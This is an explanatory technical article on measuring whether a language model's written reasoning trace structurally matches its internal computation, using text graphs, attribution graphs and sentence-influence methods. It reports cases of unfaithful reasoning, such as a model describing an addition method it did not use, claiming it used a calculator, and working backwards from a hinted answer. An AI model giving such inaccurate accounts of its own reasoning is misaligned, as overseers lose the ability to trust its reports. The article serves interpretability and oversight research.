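# Judging structural correspondence between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation

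## Written reasoning, internal computation and what a match between them means

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Writing it often improves the answer on problems that take several steps. People who want to know how a model arrived at an answer usually start by inspecting the trace.

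A model produces each token through a computation that the reader does not see. It passes long lists of numbers, called internal states, through a stack of layers, which transform them and mix in information from earlier tokens. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. A reasoning trace is a handful of sentences, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation accurately.

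One way to check is to compare structure. In both the trace and the computation, some parts depend on others, so a researcher can draw each as a graph, with points for the parts and arrows for the dependencies, and measure how similar the two graphs are. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with graphs of sentences in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, and took a large distance between the graphs as a sign that the trace misrepresents the computation. A structural score is any number that expresses how similar two such graphs are. It is hard to know what a good score is evidence of.

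A small example helps to keep the possibilities apart. A customer buys three boxes of 4 pens at £2 a pen and gets £5 off. What does the customer pay? A model writes:

1. Three boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens.
2. At £2 each, 12 pens cost £24.
3. The discount is £5.
4. The customer pays £19.

Each sentence is one step. Step 4 states the answer, so it stands for the answer in the graphs below.

### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

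All four steps are true and anyone can follow them, but that doesn't establish how the model got to £19. The trace must also be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness, because a sound argument for solving the task exists independently of how any particular model makes its decision.

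In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, for 36+59, and it answered 95. Their analysis of its internal states found parallel routes to the answer. One route estimated the sum at around 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation is arithmetically correct, and it is plausible because schools teach that method, but it does not describe what the model had done.

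The model wrote that explanation after its answer, so it is not strictly a reasoning trace. Lindsey and colleagues also studied actual traces. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and its internal activity showed it doing so. On a problem that needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, but they could not rule out one that their method missed. When the prompt included an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand, the model reasoned backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it. Changing the suggested answer changed the result the steps reached. The researchers chose these cases, all from one model, and their method gave them satisfying insight on only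 about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases show that unfaithful traces exist, but not how common they are.

A trace can also be faithful but wrong. If the model writes £26 at step 2 by mistake, carries the £26 forward and answers £21, its trace may still be entirely faithful. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the task's correct answers as their standard. They also rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful and so rate its plausibility instead. If they understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. This objection has some force against current work on structural scores. Shen and colleagues trained and tested their detector on labels that human annotators had assigned using set criteria for unfaithfulness, and such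 labels may partly reflect how the trace looked to a reader.

Correctness is also a poor substitute for faithfulness, though it is easy to measure. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier on structural properties of a model's internal graphs to predict whether a reasoning step was right or wrong. On synthetic arithmetic, it rated a wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a right one about 92% of the time, against 76% for the best rival method; on school word problems the figure was 70%. This is good evidence that the structure of a computation carries information about errors, but it is not evidence about faithfulness, because the classifier never compares the computation with the dependencies in the text. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how far a model's predictions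 depended on earlier steps that the text gave no reason to depend on. Across mathematical and multi-hop questions (questions that require combining several facts), this kind of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

Structural comparison tests for a step-by-step match, so even identical outputs would not be enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation matches the model's internal mechanism at each step. For example, a model could calculate the price of one box as £8, multiply by three and subtract £5. Its answers would agree with the trace above on every question of this form, even though it never counted 12 pens.

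Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to pass a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness, because an explanation is an approximation and loses something, so they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A numerical score suits that view if it measures faithfulness and not something similar.

### Graphs and node matchings

A graph consists of nodes, drawn as points, and edges, drawn as lines between them, or as arrows if the edges are directed. In the text graph of the pen problem, the nodes are the four steps, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the text presents the first as support for the second. The pen count supports the cost, and the cost and the discount together support the answer, so the arrows are 1→2, 2→4 and 3→4.

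A computation graph can have the same four nodes, but the arrow 1→2 now means that step 1 influenced step 2 when the model ran, whereas in the text graph it means that step 2 ought to follow from step 1, given the wording. The comparison is only interesting because of this difference.

Both graphs are directed acyclic graphs, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that a cycle would require at least one step to depend on a later one, but a model that writes in order can use only the question and the steps it has already written. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses directed acyclic graphs for logical deduction and code generation as well as arithmetic word problems. It describes the graphs by how deep in the reasoning a node is, how far apart two nodes are, and whether an arrow joins them directly. In the text graph above, steps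 1 and 4 are two arrows apart, with no direct arrow between them.

A subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and some or all of the arrows between them. A node matching assigns the nodes of one graph to the nodes of another. Two graphs *G* and *H* are isomorphic if they differ only in how their nodes are labeled. Formally, there is a one-to-one matching *f* that covers all the nodes of both graphs, such that *u*→*v* is an arrow in *G* exactly when *f*(*u*)→*f*(*v*) is an arrow in *H*.

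Here are three computation graphs that a researcher might find for the pen problem.

| Graph | Arrows | Relation to the text graph |
|---|---|---|
| Text graph | 1→2, 2→4, 3→4 | |
| A | 1→2, 2→4, 3→4 | Identical |
| B | 2→3, 3→4, 1→4 | Same shape, but only 3→4 in common |
| C | 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 2→3, 2→4, 3→4 | All three arrows of the text graph, and three more |

Like the text graph, graph B has a chain of two arrows leading to step 4 and a separate arrow into step 4. If we match step 1 of the text to step 2 of the computation, step 2 to step 3, step 3 to step 1, and step 4 to itself, every arrow lands on an arrow, so the graphs are isomorphic. But this matching pairs "12 pens" with "£24", and "£24" with "the discount is £5". In terms of the problem, B describes a model in which the pen count affected the answer directly and the £24 affected it only through the sentence about the discount,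 which is not the reasoning the text gives.

Graph C has an arrow from every step to every later step, so it contains as a subgraph every graph on the four steps whose arrows all point forward, including the text graph and B. Finding the text graph inside C therefore provides no information about this trace.

### Three claims that a score might support

The weakest claim is that the two graphs have the same shape, meaning that some node matching maps the arrows of one graph onto the arrows of the other. This claim holds for A and B but not for C, because C has twice as many arrows as the text graph.

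A stronger claim is that each step depends on the same steps in the computation as in the text. This dependency claim fixes the matching in advance, pairing step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2, and so on. It implies the shape claim, which requires only that the arrows agree under some matching. The reverse does not hold, because B satisfies the shape claim but not the dependency claim. Only A satisfies the dependency claim in full. C has all the text's dependencies plus three more, and whether that makes it a near match or a poor one depends on how a score treats extra arrows.

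Matching the nodes is easy here because they are the same four sentences in both graphs. The nodes of an attribution graph are internal features of the model, so they have no ready-made pairing with the sentences, and someone has to construct one or search for it. Biologists face the same problem when they align the protein networks of two species, and they usually don't know the correct alignment. A search that is free to pick the best matching may establish only the shape claim.

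The strongest claim, the use claim, is that the model used the written steps to reach its answer, following the dependencies that the text presents. The claim has to specify those dependencies because a model might draw on all four sentences in some pattern that the text does not suggest. The use claim therefore includes the dependency claim and adds that the answer came about through the written steps.

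The addition is needed because the use claim can fail even for graph A. The question contains every number needed for the answer, but none of the graphs has a node for it. A model could work out £19 while reading the question and then write four sentences that influence one another exactly as the text graph shows. The arrows into step 4 would then represent influence on how the model phrased the sentence, while the number 19 came from its reading of the question, which the graph leaves out.

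There is evidence that answers are often available this early. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, to think step by step through 400 questions, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They used two methods that decode internal states into words to check whether the final answer was already the top-ranked word somewhere in the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Depending on the method, it was for 89–92% of questions about a single fact, 39–43% of questions that combine two facts, and 53–63% of deductions and other problems with several steps in a row. A plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5% of the time in these groups. For puzzles about putting objects in order, however, the right answer was readable beforehand in only 5–7% of cases, less often than a wrong one.

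A model does not necessarily use an answer that is readable inside it, and Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment that could show whether it does. In a separate experiment, they edited a readable intermediate answer and found that the effect depended on where they made the edit. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and "Texas" is readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Across 40 pairs of such questions, swapping the state for another at the city's name made the model give the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same swap at the last word did so at most 8% of the time.

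The best evidence for the use claim comes from arithmetic much like the pen problem. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues gave nine models problems such as A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from an internal state. Before the chain of thought began, the probes predicted the final answer correctly 18–26% of the time. At some point during the chain, their accuracy rose above 93% in every model. Changing internal states within the chain could change the final answer, but changing those in the question did not. The authors conclude that the models computed their results as they wrote, and that the chains were faithful.

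The probing evidence for that argument is weaker than it looks. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that tokens from the question leave traces in later internal states, so a probe that seems to detect a computed value may be detecting the numbers it was computed from. A failed probe is also poor evidence that a value is absent. In four models, comparisons between prompts that differed in one digit showed that the digit was present at the end of the prompt, yet ordinary probes found it at most 52% of the time, even with 45,000 training questions. Shalev Merin then retested the arithmetic result by replacing internal states. When the model answered without a chain, there was no sign that it carried an intermediate result forward by itself from the equation that produced it, which is consistent with Kudo and colleagues. When the model wrote a chain, the test was inconclusive,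 so the evidence for that case, which matters most here, comes mainly from the original interventions.

The use claim may also hold for only part of a trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. It typically jumped to a high level well before the reasoning ended, often within a single step, and later steps left it unchanged. Difficulty seems to matter. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could decode the answers of two large models long before the text revealed them, especially on easy recall questions, while hard multi-step science questions showed more signs of genuine reasoning. Most tests of faithfulness would miss such differences within a trace because, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out, they assess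 the faithfulness of a whole response rather than the contribution of individual steps.

In the pen problem, "The discount is £5" is an obvious candidate for an idle step, because it only repeats the question and the model could take the £5 directly from there. The arrow 3→4 would then be missing from the computation, even if the model did get from 12 pens to £24 to £19 as it wrote.

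## Drawing the graph of the written reasoning

A careful annotator could draw the text graph of the pen problem without the arrow from "The discount is £5" to the answer. If a model takes the £5 directly from the question, its computation would then match the text graph instead of conflicting with it. An annotator has to make hundreds of such choices for a long trace.

To draw a text graph, an annotator cuts the trace into steps, decides what an arrow means, and then draws the arrows. A second annotator should repeat the work independently to show how much of the graph depends on who drew it.

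### Cutting the trace into steps

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways to divide written reasoning into steps: at tokens or sentences, at paragraph breaks, at markers the model inserts as it writes, and at boundaries a language model chooses when asked to divide the finished text. Most work splits at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This takes little compute, but *StepWiser* (2025) notes that a blank line often separates an explanation from its equation, which turns one logical step into two nodes.

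A language model can divide the text into steps by meaning instead, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that the step boundaries change from one run to the next and that the model may alter the text while copying it. Rules based on transition words avoid both problems. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested such rules on 545 traces from one model. About 91.5% of the resulting steps matched those of a language model, and nearly all the rest combined steps that the language model had separated. The comparison did not include steps marked by people.

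The size of the steps matters more than the tool. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split the same 100 traces by paragraph and by sentence, and got an average of 112 paragraphs or 182 sentences per trace. Step size sometimes depends on the compute available. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merged neighbouring steps in any trace with more than 100, to limit the compute needed to calculate the influence between them.

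If an annotator of the pen problem merges steps 1 and 2 into a single step, "Three boxes of 4 pens at £2 each cost £24", the graph has two arrows, both pointing at the answer, and no longer contains a chain. A model that works out £8 per box and multiplies by three fits this graph, because the pen count no longer has its own node. Coarse steps can therefore hide a mismatch between the written reasoning and the computation, while finer steps add nodes, such as "Okay, let's see", that may correspond to nothing in the computation.

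### What an arrow means

An arrow can stand for logical support. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any member were removed. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but let the annotator also use the question. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the final answer in the pen problem needs only the £24 from step 2, so the arrow from step 3 disappears.

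Their version also requires that a step follow "locally" from its support. Without that word, the question alone would imply every step of a correct solution, and the graph would have no arrows. The annotator has to judge how large an inference counts as local. There can also be more than one smallest sufficient set. If a trace finds the £24 twice, once from 12 pens and once from three boxes at £8, either result supports the answer, and the annotator has to pick one.

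Much of a real trace, such as "Let me double-check", is not a premise for anything. That sentence still explains why the next ones are there. An arrow for a discourse relation records this kind of link, where one sentence plans, carries out, questions or corrects another.

The third meaning is the dependency a reader perceives, which is a belief about what the model relied on when it wrote a sentence. People who read a trace to find out how a model reached its answer are looking for this kind of dependency. It is the only one of the three that can be wrong about the model.

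In all three, someone who reads the trace draws the graph. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, instead asked the model to list the sub-questions it would need to answer, answer them and connect them into a graph. The result is the model's own account of its reasoning, which may be no more reliable than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did addition.

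### Annotating a trace and checking agreement

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed scheme for discourse relations. A node is usually a sentence, but the scheme splits a sentence if its clauses do different jobs, such as stating a result and then proposing to check it. Each node has one of eight types: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. The graph also includes the question as context. Each arrow runs from earlier text to later text and has one of 14 labels.

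| Group | Labels | What the arrow records |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | How a step derives from earlier premises, plans or facts |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | What led to a plan, or what the plan replaces or checks |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | The model's stated attitude to an earlier step |
| Validate | support, attack | Whether a later statement agrees with an earlier one or contradicts it |

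Of the labels, only "infer" comes close to meaning logical support. Anyone who drops the labels before computing a score treats a correction of a step the same as an inference from it.

Four of the authors annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, with two people working independently on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.89 for node types and 0.92 for arrows and their labels, where 0.8 usually counts as reliable. So the people who designed the scheme can apply it consistently, but others might not. The figures don't measure agreement on how to split a trace into steps, because one author had split every trace beforehand and both annotators used those steps.

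Annotating by hand is slow, so Lee and colleagues had Google's Gemini models annotate another 1,260 traces, with about 248,000 steps. Against the human annotations, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.65 for arrows. F1 combines precision (the share of the drawn arrows that are right) with recall (the share of the right arrows that were drawn). If the two are equal, a score of 0.65 means that about a third of the drawn arrows are wrong and about a third of the real ones are missing. In some of these errors, only the arrow's label is wrong. The best model repeatedly failed to respond for 289 of the traces, so a weaker model with an F1 of 0.58 annotated those. When a person corrected the automatic graphs of 30 traces, the originals scored 0.87 against the corrected versions, but people editing a draft tend to keep parts of it that they would not have produced from scratch.

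This limits any later comparison. Even if a trace were perfectly faithful, so that the computation graph was identical to the text graph a person would draw, an automatic text graph of this quality would share only about two thirds of its arrows with the computation graph.

Liu and colleagues report much better agreement. They gave three language models the same steps and instructions, and the models' graphs matched one another with an edge F1 of 0.92 to 0.95. Their task was easier because it used only one kind of arrow and model answers written in a prescribed step format. They also compared the models with one another, not with people, so mistakes the models share count as agreement.

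The wording of the prompt also affects the graph. Mukherjee and colleagues compared asking GPT-4o for all the premises of a step at once with asking about each earlier step separately. On correct solutions to school word problems, the separate questions raised recall from 94% to 99% but cut precision from 89% to 75%, because the model began to include steps that mattered only indirectly. In the pen problem, that would add an arrow from the pen count straight to the answer. An extra premise does little harm when checking steps for errors, as Mukherjee and colleagues were doing, but in a graph comparison it is as much an error as a missing one. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) is therefore better suited to graph comparison. It tells the model to list only direct dependencies, give each a confidence, and exclude any below 0.3. The prompt in *Thought Anchors* (2025) asks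 for every earlier sentence that a sentence uses and repeatedly warns against forgetting distant ones, which probably produces a denser graph from the same trace.

Text graphs are sparse. In ReasoningFlow, the average number of incoming arrows per node stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 for every model and dataset, though the size of the graphs varied widely. QwQ-32B's graphs averaged 456 nodes on competition mathematics. A graph of that size could have over 100,000 forward arrows but has roughly 600 to 900.

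### Can readers tell which steps the model relied on?

High agreement shows that annotators see the same structure in the text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether the dependencies that readers perceive are the ones that affect the model.

Levy and colleagues took traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 school arithmetic problems. They deleted only one sentence that came before a target sentence, then had the model write the target again. A language model rated how similar the old and new versions were. The deleted sentence counted as an influence on the target if the versions were clearly different, and as not an influence if they were nearly the same. They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions, each with four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was an influence.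 Participants also saw how the target would begin without the influencing sentence.

The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% by chance. The best participant scored 48%. Technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Participants' accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants picked the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

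One question shows what went wrong. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts to plan instead of listing the facts. The obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, is wrong.

A reader who connects the two sentences about sprint length has understood the text. A graph drawn by readers can still describe the text well despite this result, because the participants had to predict what the model would do, which is a different task from identifying what the text presents as support. But the result does mean that such a graph reveals very little about the computation, however well its annotators agree. Lee and colleagues likewise found that their arrows fit poorly with influence measured inside the model.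 The result also suggests that a graph of logical support omits some sentences that have a considerable effect on the model, such as "let me break this down", because they aren't premises for any other sentence.

The step-removal measure also has weaknesses, so 29% is not a clean estimate of how badly people read traces. For example, the question also gives the length of a sprint, so when the earlier sentence about it is removed, the model can get the number from the question. The test then shows no influence, even if the model had originally used the sentence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing a single step often has no measurable effect, and removes groups of steps for that reason.

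The test also leaves out the sentence immediately before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence may write it again. This excludes the many plans that come one sentence before the step that carries them out. The test can also count an influence when the next sentence changes but the reasoning stays the same. In one question, the model worked out a quarter of 16 by dividing by 4, and the test counted an earlier sentence as an influence because without it the model began to multiply by 0.25 instead. Because the model always chose its most likely next token, the test would miss any influence too small to change that choice.

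Regenerating one sentence also can't show what happens later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2025) notes that a model may repeat the content of a removed step further on, and measures how many times a trace has to be resampled before that content stops reappearing. Important planning statements were hard to eliminate this way but had large effects once they were gone, so a single deletion would understate their influence on the answer.

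### Restatements and abandoned branches

Long traces often restate facts. When a step uses a restated fact, ReasoningFlow draws the arrow from the earliest statement of the fact, not from the copy. In the pen problem, the arrow for the discount therefore starts at the question, and step 3 has no outgoing arrow. This rule keeps the graph tidy, but a model may well read the number from the nearest copy. Its computation would then seem to conflict with the text, even though the trace leaves nothing out.

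*Topology of Reasoning* (2025) merges similar steps into one node and uses arrows to record the order in which the model visits the nodes. If the model returns to an earlier idea, the graph has a cycle. Such a graph can show how much a model goes back over its work, but it can't be matched arrow for arrow with an acyclic graph of dependencies.

Models also start lines of reasoning that they later drop. Lee and colleagues found that 80% of the erroneous steps in traces from reasoning models had no path to the final answer. They checked 30 of these steps by hand, and a missing arrow explained only 10% of them. In most cases, the model had switched to another approach or corrected itself. By the measure in *APR* (2026), about 40% of the average trace is redundant, whether or not the answer is right.

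An annotator can keep the abandoned branches or prune them. Pruning seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed every step without a path to the answer and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. But the model computed those branches, so they will appear in a graph of its computation unless the researcher prunes that graph too. Using the text to decide what to prune from both graphs would assume that a dead end in the text is also a dead end in the computation, which is one of the things the comparison is meant to test.

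## Drawing the graph of the internal computation

To check whether a dead end in the text was also a dead end in the computation, a researcher needs a computation graph drawn independently of the text graph. The researcher can trace influence between small components inside the model, but this yields thousands of nodes that must then be combined into steps. Alternatively, the researcher can use the sentences of the written reasoning as nodes, hide or remove one, and measure the effect on later sentences.

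### Tracing influence between features

Most language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the internal state at each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Neurons are the obvious choice of node, but in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) considered them hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

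They replaced the MLPs with a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the MLPs' output by adding together contributions from a very large set of features. The training penalises having many features active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a sum ending in 5. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

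An attribution graph explains one output token for one prompt. The researcher runs the model and records the active features. Each feature active at a given token becomes a node, as do the prompt tokens and the candidate output tokens. The transcoder is an imperfect copy. The best one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. The researcher therefore works out what the transcoder misses and adds it to the graph as error nodes. With these errors included, the copy gives exactly the model's output on that prompt.

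To calculate the arrows, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the values they had when the model ran. They also freeze the factors by which the model rescales its internal states. The direct effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then a simple product:

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the source's activation, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the effective weight, summed over every route from source to target that does not pass through another feature. If a feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 3 and an effective weight of 0.4 to a feature for "6 plus 9", the arrow between them has a weight of 1.2. A negative weight means that the source suppresses the target. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

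Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune them, the researcher ignores their signs, rescales the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and multiplies the weights along each chain of arrows. If "ends in 6" supplies half the input to "6 plus 9", which supplies 40% of the input to the answer, then its influence on the answer by that route is 0.2. A node's score is the sum of its influence over all routes. By default, the method keeps the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that hold about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They give the following figures for one prompt about an acronym.

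| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that the graph still accounts for. Errors and pruned nodes both lower it.

Pruning also depends on which output token the graph explains. If that token is the final answer, features that contributed only to an abandoned branch have little influence and are removed, even if the text graph includes that branch. Zhao and colleagues drew a separate graph for each reasoning step of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, and pruned each graph to keep about 80% of the influence on that step's output. They used the graphs separately, as data for their error classifier, and did not join them into a graph of steps.

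### What an attribution graph leaves out

Because the method freezes attention, the graph does not show how the model determined where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and traced its answer, "B". The graph attributed the answer to a feature active just after "(b)" in the question. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that part of the computation worked by directing attention.

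This omission is especially serious for reasoning traces because their steps occupy different tokens. Inside the model, only attention carries information between tokens, so every arrow between two steps runs through it. In the pen problem, an attribution graph could show that the £24 from step 2 reached step 4, but not why the model used the £24 rather than the 12 pens. An arrow can also be missing altogether. When the model completed the acronym of a "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by changing attention.

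Error nodes also leave gaps in the graph. They have no incoming arrows, so a researcher can't trace influence back past them. Groups at five organisations have replicated and extended the method. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they write that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Suppressed features are also missing, because the graph includes only active ones. For example, Haiku may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, which the graph would then leave out.

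The design of the transcoder affects the graph's shape. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to all later layers, while a per-layer transcoder has separate features for each layer. For a prompt that asks which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 arrows long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer graph merged these features into the first layer. If the model builds up the concept over several layers, the merged graph misrepresents its mechanism. Any score that depends on path length would differ between the two graphs, although the model's computation is the same.

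Experiments give the graphs some support. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts, and the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. The graphs were much worse at predicting effects many layers away. Such experiments are a weak test of direct arrows. With attention frozen, the experiment relies on the same fixed weights as the graph, so switching off a feature is almost certain to change the features it points to. Only effects further along a chain could seriously challenge the graph.

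### Measuring influence between sentences

*Thought Anchors* measures influence between sentences directly, in two ways. It uses 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Resampling measures how much a sentence changes the chance that a later one appears. The model continues the trace 100 times from just after sentence *i*, and 100 times from just before it, so that it writes a new sentence in its place. The researchers keep only the replacements that differ in meaning from the original. The influence of *i* on a later sentence *j* is then

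influence(*i*→*j*) = P(*j* appears, given *i*) − P(*j* appears, given a different sentence in place of *i*)

Sentence *j* counts as appearing if an automatic similarity measure finds a sentence in the continuation that is close enough in meaning. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Influence can also be negative. Adding up all the 4s lowered the chance that the model would go back and check the hundreds place by 0.22. The estimates become unreliable if fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original.

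Attention suppression leaves the text of the trace unchanged. The researchers block all attention to sentence *i* in every layer and measure how much this shifts the model's predictions for each token of a later sentence. The average shift, on a logarithmic scale, is the influence of *i* on that sentence.

Resampling includes indirect effects, because everything after the replaced sentence can change. In the pen problem, a different pen count would change the £24 and then the £19, which would create an arrow 1→4. Under suppression, the £24 stays in the text and step 4 can still use it, so 1→4 should be weak. Suppression is therefore a better match for a text graph of direct dependencies. However, the model was never trained with sentences blocked, and that alone may shift its predictions.

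The researchers compared the two measures to see whether suppression could be trusted. The rank correlation between them was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given that the measures capture different effects and resampling is noisy. But the correlation is too weak for one measure to replace the other, and a graph of the strongest arrows would look quite different depending on the measure used.

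AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. It deletes one sentence at a time, from the question as well as the trace, and measures the log probability of each later sentence as the model originally wrote it, averaged over its tokens. It then fits a linear model for each sentence *t*:

log P(*t*) ≈ constant + the sum of *b*(*i*→*t*) over all earlier sentences *i* that are present

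Each *b*(*i*→*t*) is the weight of an arrow. If the method deletes only one sentence at a time, the weight is the drop in log probability when sentence *i* is missing. This takes one run of the model per sentence, whereas resampling takes many full continuations.

AttriCoT treats the question's sentences as nodes, so it could in principle show whether a model took the £5 from the question or from step 3. But as in Levy and colleagues' test, deleting one copy shows little if the other is enough. Deleting pairs of sentences as well as single ones improved the results only slightly, and a linear model cannot represent that either sentence alone is enough. The question nodes are still useful because a graph without them would miss the model's reliance on the question. In traces from four reasoning models, this reliance was high at the start, fell, and rose again after the middle, perhaps because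 the models were checking their answers against the question.

To evaluate the arrows, the researchers deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log probability of the later sentence fell. On school arithmetic, AttriCoT scored 3–19% higher than the better version of attention suppression, depending on the model. The test favours AttriCoT because both use the same deletions and log probabilities. AttriCoT also scored 1.4 to 2.3 times as high as the best ranking that language models produced just by reading the text. Language models, like Levy and colleagues' human readers, seem to be poor at telling from the text which sentences influenced a later one.

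### Putting internal states into words

Other methods decode what an internal state contains. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens has a matrix that estimates how a change in the internal state at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over a large body of ordinary text. Multiplying a state by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step ranks the words that the state inclines the model to write, at that point or later.

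Wang and colleagues applied the lens at the ends of sentences and clauses, and compared traces labelled faithful with traces labelled unfaithful. In faithful traces, the states leaned towards words about the context of the problem, and later towards words about checking. In unfaithful traces, the context words faded early and were replaced by words for explaining and reporting. A classifier using these readings averaged about 0.74 accuracy over five datasets, with faithful and unfaithful traces weighted equally. The best rival method averaged about 0.65.

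Readouts like these give a researcher the content of the graph's nodes but not the arrows between them. If "24" ranks high at the end of step 2 and "19" ranks high at step 4, the model may have computed the 19 from the 24, or it may have computed both from the question. To draw an arrow between them, a researcher has to change the 24 and see whether the 19 changes too.

### Collapsing features into steps

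A pruned attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, while the text graph of a short trace may have ten nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combine features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. They merge, for example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. To calculate the arrow between two supernodes, they add up the input from all the source features and take a weighted average over the target features. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, and they acknowledge that grouping by hand is somewhat subjective.

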